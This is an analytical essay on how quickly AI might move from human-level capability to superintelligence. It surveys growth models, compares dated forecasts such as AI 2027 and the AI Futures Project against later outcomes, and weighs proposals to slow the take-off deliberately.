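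They simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If the whole economy starts to improve as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk in May, Jones put growth in 2040 higher, at 13%, so the results are still changing.

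The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's work is the measurement. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call heroic. Their simulations also start from a record of machines that each did a few tasks, and AI that can learn most tasks may not follow that record. Coey (2026) explains in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two camps differ mainly over how seriously to take such bottlenecks.

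Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the forecast as too pessimistic and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It accepts that weak links will remain but argues that the elasticity stops mattering in the way Jones and Tonetti describe once human labour is no longer one of them. Robots as capable as a typical worker might arrive around 2030, and the limits after that would be things like energy, which machines can help to expand.

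The logic is sound, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth also explodes once machines can do everything. The date is doubtful because the blog post extrapolates from benchmarks of cognitive work to physical work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with the exception of self-driving cars. A superintelligence might solve robotics quickly, but factories would then have to build the robots.

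### Getting round the slow steps

Amdahl's law treats the division of a job into fast and slow parts as fixed, but people can change it. In the twelve-year drug programme, the eight years of trials include recruiting patients, preparing documents and waiting between phases. If these take up three of the eight years and AI cuts that to six months, the whole programme, with the faster discovery, would take about five and a half years, making it 2.2 times as fast. Most of the remaining time would be spent observing what the drug does to people.

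Simulation could also shorten drug testing. A good enough model of how the body absorbs and clears a drug might replace some early tests of dosage. Replacing the large final trials would be much harder, because developers would first need evidence that the simulation predicts rare side effects and long-term benefits. Gathering that evidence means comparing the simulation with real trials, so regulators would come to trust even an excellent simulator only as fast as those trials could be run.

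Some delays come from rules. Forethought cites the approval of Pfizer's Covid vaccine in the United States, where a key meeting of advisers took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government could quickly remove that delay if it wanted to, but it couldn't shorten the time needed to follow patients for two years.

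New companies can also avoid the slow reorganisation that old ones go through. Waymo, for example, started its own taxi service instead of waiting for existing taxi firms to change. A law firm or design studio that starts with AI agents has no old departments to rearrange and can take customers from firms that do, so competition may spread AI faster than the history of electricity suggests. New firms still need the same licences, though, and California's order stopped Waymo just as it would have stopped an established company.

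### A century of technology in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the best-developed reply to the weak-link argument. In Forethought's essay on preparing for an intelligence explosion, they argue that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, so that the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later.

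They assume that technology grows at a rate proportional to

S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is 0.75, to allow for duplicated work, and β is 2.4, because ideas get harder to find. In the past, research effort grew by about 4% a year, which in this formula sustains growth in technology of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Making technology advance ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as much effort at once. Keeping up that pace for a decade, as ideas get harder, requires effort to grow another 40% a year, or 29-fold. Altogether, research effort has to rise about 600-fold.

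That is much less than they expect AI to provide. Their conservative scenario assumes no feedback from AI research and no further growth in training runs. In it, once AI research effort matches the total human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. That would be enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this counts only thinking, while research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that can't be hurried. They answer that researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could plan each experiment far better, reuse old data and rely on simulations. It would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of work on designing the most informative trials. They add that overall progress is an average over many technologies. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, enough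 progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to the century of progress.

They disagree with Jones and Tonetti on the last point. Averaging over fields lets great progress in some make up for none in others, but if fields are complements, the slowest ones determine how much people's lives improve. Both views could therefore be right about the same decade, which might bring 300 years of progress in mathematics and software while a cancer patient received much the same treatment as before.

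The strongest objection to the essay's numbers is in a footnote that credits Trammell. Suppose that AI researchers do the work that divides easily first, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort would then make technology advance about 13 times as fast as now, but effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. Averaged over the ten years, the rate would be about seven times today's, giving 70 years of progress, and less once ideas get harder to find. Progress would still become several times faster under this assumption, but the decade might not produce a full century of it.

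Faster technological progress would also strain the institutions that have to approve new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to today's pace of change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Regulators, judges and voters would fall behind even if they worked as quickly as they do now.

### Where superhuman skill takes effect at once

In a few fields, a better system can have an effect with almost no delay. AI research is one, because companies can use their own new models at once, although computing power is the most likely constraint. Software is another, because a company can test new code within minutes and send it to millions of users the same day, although banks and hospitals will take longer to install it.

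Cyber attack is faster still, since an attacker doesn't need a licence, a customer's trust or a reliable result every time. Jones notes that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even though they delay its benefits. Something valuable needs every link to work, so an attacker can ruin the whole by breaking one. An AI that excelled only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had made the economy much richer. Defenders can use the same AI to find the flaws first, but thousands of organisations then have to install the fixes.

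In other fields, even a superhuman system has to wait for other steps. Testing a new medicine takes as long as patients' bodies take to respond, and a driverless car needs permission to operate. An AI lawyer might write a perfect claim in a minute and still wait a year for a hearing. If everybody could file such claims cheaply, the queue would get longer, so a superhuman lawyer could make the courts slower until the courts also used AI or took on more judges.

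Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests measuring take-off by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots, because everyone can see it. On the fast view she describes, AI research accelerates for months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries of inventions arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't improve explosively until machines also build the chips, factories and power stations it needs, so people see physical changes earlier and the transformation takes years. Many sceptics think automating research will raise growth only slightly or just stop it from falling. Progress so far in hospitals and on building sites is consistent with all three views.

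## Forecasts of the interval and how they have fared

No take-off has happened yet, so nobody can check a forecast of its length against the outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that people who forecast human-level AI have no resolved forecasts to calibrate their methods against. The best available test is how well the same people have predicted the years before take-off.

### Surveys of researchers and Davidson's model

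AI Impacts' 2022 survey asked AI researchers to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how soon afterwards machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty, compared with 10% and 50% in 2016. Machines that beat people at every task are already well beyond the typical person, so the survey does not cover the time between human-level AI and that point.

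Answers like these depend heavily on wording. In a later survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues treat the second question as also covering adoption, but researchers were told to consider only what was feasible. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

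Davidson's 2023 model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. Even assuming no jumps in progress, he put the chance of less than a year at about 15%. In his simulations, AI's help with its own development made the interval about 2.5 times shorter. But he warned that AI might perform the first 20% of tasks in ways that don't extend to the rest. Most people farmed in 1700, for example, and over 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time may since have been automated by machines that were little use for anything else.

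The result depends strongly on how much training human-level AI requires. Davidson's central assumption was 10³⁶ calculations with 2020 algorithms. With a requirement of about 10³¹, his estimated chance of a take-off in under a year rose from 25% to 40%. If algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations today is equivalent to between 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10³⁰ with 2020 algorithms. AI that reached human level in the next year or two would therefore probably have needed much closer to 10³¹ than 10³⁶, and Davidson's model would then imply a faster take-off than his published median.

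### The AI 2027 take-off forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company whose AI takes over its research during 2027. The calculation behind it is in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. This is an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best programmer, but faster and more cheaply. For each later stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to reach it without AI's help or more computing power for training, and then how much AI would speed them up.

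| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI during the stage | Median date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| SAR to an AI vastly better than the best AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

A constant fivefold speed-up would cut the first stage from four years to nearly ten months. Because the speed-up grows as the AI improves, the simulation gives a median of about four months. Four forecasters at the firm FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of six or seven months.

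In the central estimates, research that would take people 118 years is done in 13 months, but these estimates are extremely uncertain. The 80% range for how long the last stage would take people without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

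A note added to *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and reports that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication. As of February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was about one year and Lifland's about two, according to their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

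### From a straight line to a filtered model

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

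METR's assessment of Anthropic did the most to change their minds. From it they inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. That roughly matches an overall speed of 1.9 times, with AI accounting for 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The 1.7 therefore depends on METR's guess of 80%, which outsiders can hardly check.

The group used several methods to turn this into a date.

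| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of research that AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Filter the AI Futures Model to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

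The straight-line method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, and estimates when AI's judgement about which experiments to run will match that of the best researchers. This method and those based on staff reports and automation all leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, which could make their dates too late. The date based on staff reports could also be too early, if people exaggerate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues also used a simple model of Davidson's, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software intelligence explosion happens.

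The filtered model uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for uncertain quantities and lets automation speed up research over time. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In half of those, SAR arrives by February 2027. When they also required progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, the dates moved later, because in most of the futures that met the November condition, the speedup was growing more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November.

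The filtered date is so early partly because, in a typical surviving future, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. That fits poorly with METR's finding that public models are weak at tasks requiring judgement. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 did match human experts at research judgement, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

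Filtering also treats METR's estimate as certain, although even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. Suppose 4% was a fair estimate, and that an assessment like METR's would report such an acceleration half the time if it were real and a tenth of the time if it weren't. The report would then raise the chance that the acceleration is real to only 17%. If the initial chance were 20%, the report would raise it to 56%. February 2027 is therefore a sensible median only for someone who accepts METR's estimate outright, and the later dates from the simpler methods look like a better guide.

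### Other forecasts since METR's assessment

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For example, if progress stays at twice its old pace, the next year brings two years' worth of progress at the old pace, but if the pace also doubles every six months, the year brings 4.3 years' worth.

Christiano, the best-known advocate of a gradual take-off, now thinks a gradual take-off could also come very soon. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

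Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and considers even 2027 plausible. Besides METR's assessment and the year's mathematics, he cites OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. The heaviest tenth of users went from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they make discoveries. One reader replied that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the gains Patel described. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, so he doesn't think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

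In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these forecasters are moving in the right direction but that some are overreacting. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

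Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains sceptical after METR's assessment. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. His median for full automation is 2040. But he and Kokotajlo disagree less than their forecasts suggest, because both think the risk is high enough that governments need a plan.

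A white paper by Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, had taken a similar position in September. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the paper describes a scenario in which a year's worth of advances happens in a few weeks, but calls an intelligence explosion far from certain. The paper lists scarce computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs and work that is hard to automate as possible obstacles.

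### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Date | Start | End | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | AI better than people at every task | AI vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 | None |
| Davidson | 2023 | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | Median 3 years | Human-level AI by 2100 |
| Davidson | 2023 | 100% of cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year | No choice to go slower |
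| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year | No extra computing power for training |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and Kokotajlo | February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year | None stated |
| Lifland, in Lifland and Kokotajlo | February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Median about 2 years | None stated |
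| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Date of forecast | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Date of forecast | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Date of forecast | Superintelligence | Within a year | Acceleration compounds |
| Patel | November 2026 | Date of forecast | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
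| Christiano, in Patel | November 2026 | Date of forecast | Superintelligence | One in three within a year | No slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Date of forecast | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No slowdown |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Date of forecast | Software intelligence explosion | 10 to 20% within 3 years | None stated |

Most of the recent forecasts start from the present, so they combine the wait for human-level AI with the take-off. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years might expect a long wait and a take-off of six months, or a short wait and a take-off of two and a half years.

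The AI Futures Project's two forecasts together imply something about the interval. Suppose one of its forecasters gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. TED-AI can't come before SAR, because it could also do AI research. So in five out of six futures where SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI would follow by the end of that year. In those futures, only months would separate an AI that can replace AI researchers from one that can replace all white-collar workers, which requires Premise 5 to hold almost without delay.

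### How *AI 2027* compared with events

*AI 2027* made many measurable predictions, so its early part can be graded. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the measures they could check had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, the figure was about 75%.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
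| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in the length of coding tasks AI can do | Pace set in advance | 0.66 or 1.04 times that pace |

The last measure has two results because the graph published with the forecast contained an error. Progress was slower than the published curve but slightly faster than a typical trajectory from the model that was supposed to generate that curve.

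At 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off that fills 2027 in the scenario would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The slower pace would delay the start and lengthen the interval from 12 months to about 18. When Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in staff and training compute, they projected a two-year take-off, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift, which matters more for take-off, was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. That is a fair criticism of the average. Part of the shortfall arose because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Someone replying to the critic noted that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

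The AI Futures Project recreated the path of *AI 2027* in its newer model and found that it reached an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 only in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). If the estimate based on METR's work is right, progress by November was five months ahead of the scenario, which it had earlier seemed to trail. Uplift and acceleration are different measures, but they shouldn't give such different results for long. The public evidence doesn't show whether AI became much more useful to researchers during 2026, the February estimate was too low, or the METR-based estimate is too high.

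### Errors in both directions

Kokotajlo's own medians show how far a careful forecaster can move within twenty months.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

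*AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. If METR is right, AI's early help was larger than expected, so the group revised its forecast in the wrong direction.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the first move back in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. AI was completing longer coding tasks sooner than they had expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut one of the main inputs, the task length he thought full automation required, from three years to one.

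In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates. The methods were based on the length of coding tasks, companies' revenue and coding uplift. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and small changes in those inputs shift the dates. In the simplest version of the uplift method, AI now makes programmers twice as productive (an uplift of 2), the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and full automation comes when uplift reaches 20. That takes 4.25 doublings, or until about May 2028. If the doubling time is three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after an adjustment, the date is November 2027.

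Other forecasters have been wrong in both directions too. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Their forecast for the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research says it had expected AI to manage tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's test suite when the results were cheap and easy to check, but found a factor of about 20.

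Errors in both directions suggest that forecasters aren't simply biased towards early or late dates. Kokotajlo's last three revisions were all towards earlier dates, which might mean that he was slow to react. But this is weak evidence, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

The size of the errors matters more, because a forecaster whose median can move by more than a year within months needs to give a wide range. Lifland and colleagues did so in August. Lifland's 80% range for full automation of coding ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. On this record, Mowshowitz's view that SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not seems at least as reasonable as the AI Futures Project's view that it is somewhat more likely. Neither record justifies confidence in a slow take-off.

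Erdil has made predictions that people can check sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Lengthening the take-off on purpose

Almost all of these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they can, but companies or governments could choose to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that frontier companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

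If a take-off passes through five models, each much stronger than the last, and each is delayed before it can help develop its successor, the delays would add 300 to 450 days. In the feedback model with an r of 2, ten doublings of software efficiency took 10 months. Five such delays would raise that to 20 to 25 months.

A fixed wait also has the most effect when progress is fastest. A 90-day wait makes each round one and a half times as long if a new model takes six months to build, but four times as long if it takes one month. In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum generation time.

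The real delay would probably be shorter. A company could keep using its older models during the wait, and these might already do most of the research. It could also release many small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". A rule that covered only some companies would let the others catch up. Such a rule might still be worthwhile early in a take-off, but it would be hard to sustain near the end.

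Christiano wants companies to stop improving algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that if a company slowed down halfway through an intelligence explosion, China would steal the system and carry on. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the September white paper calls for ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research if that becomes necessary.

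A pause before human-level AI would delay the take-off without necessarily lengthening it. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they would restart with more computing power for experiments and for running copies of their AI, and the take-off might be faster than without the pause. Limits could lengthen the interval only if they applied while AI was improving AI, as Amodei's wait would, or restricted the chips that companies can use for research.

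Deliberate pacing would also make the forecasts harder to judge. If governments imposed long waits in 2027 and SAR arrived in 2030, the AI Futures Project's forecast might still have been right about what was technically possible. Forecasts can also help bring about such waits by persuading people that there is little time.
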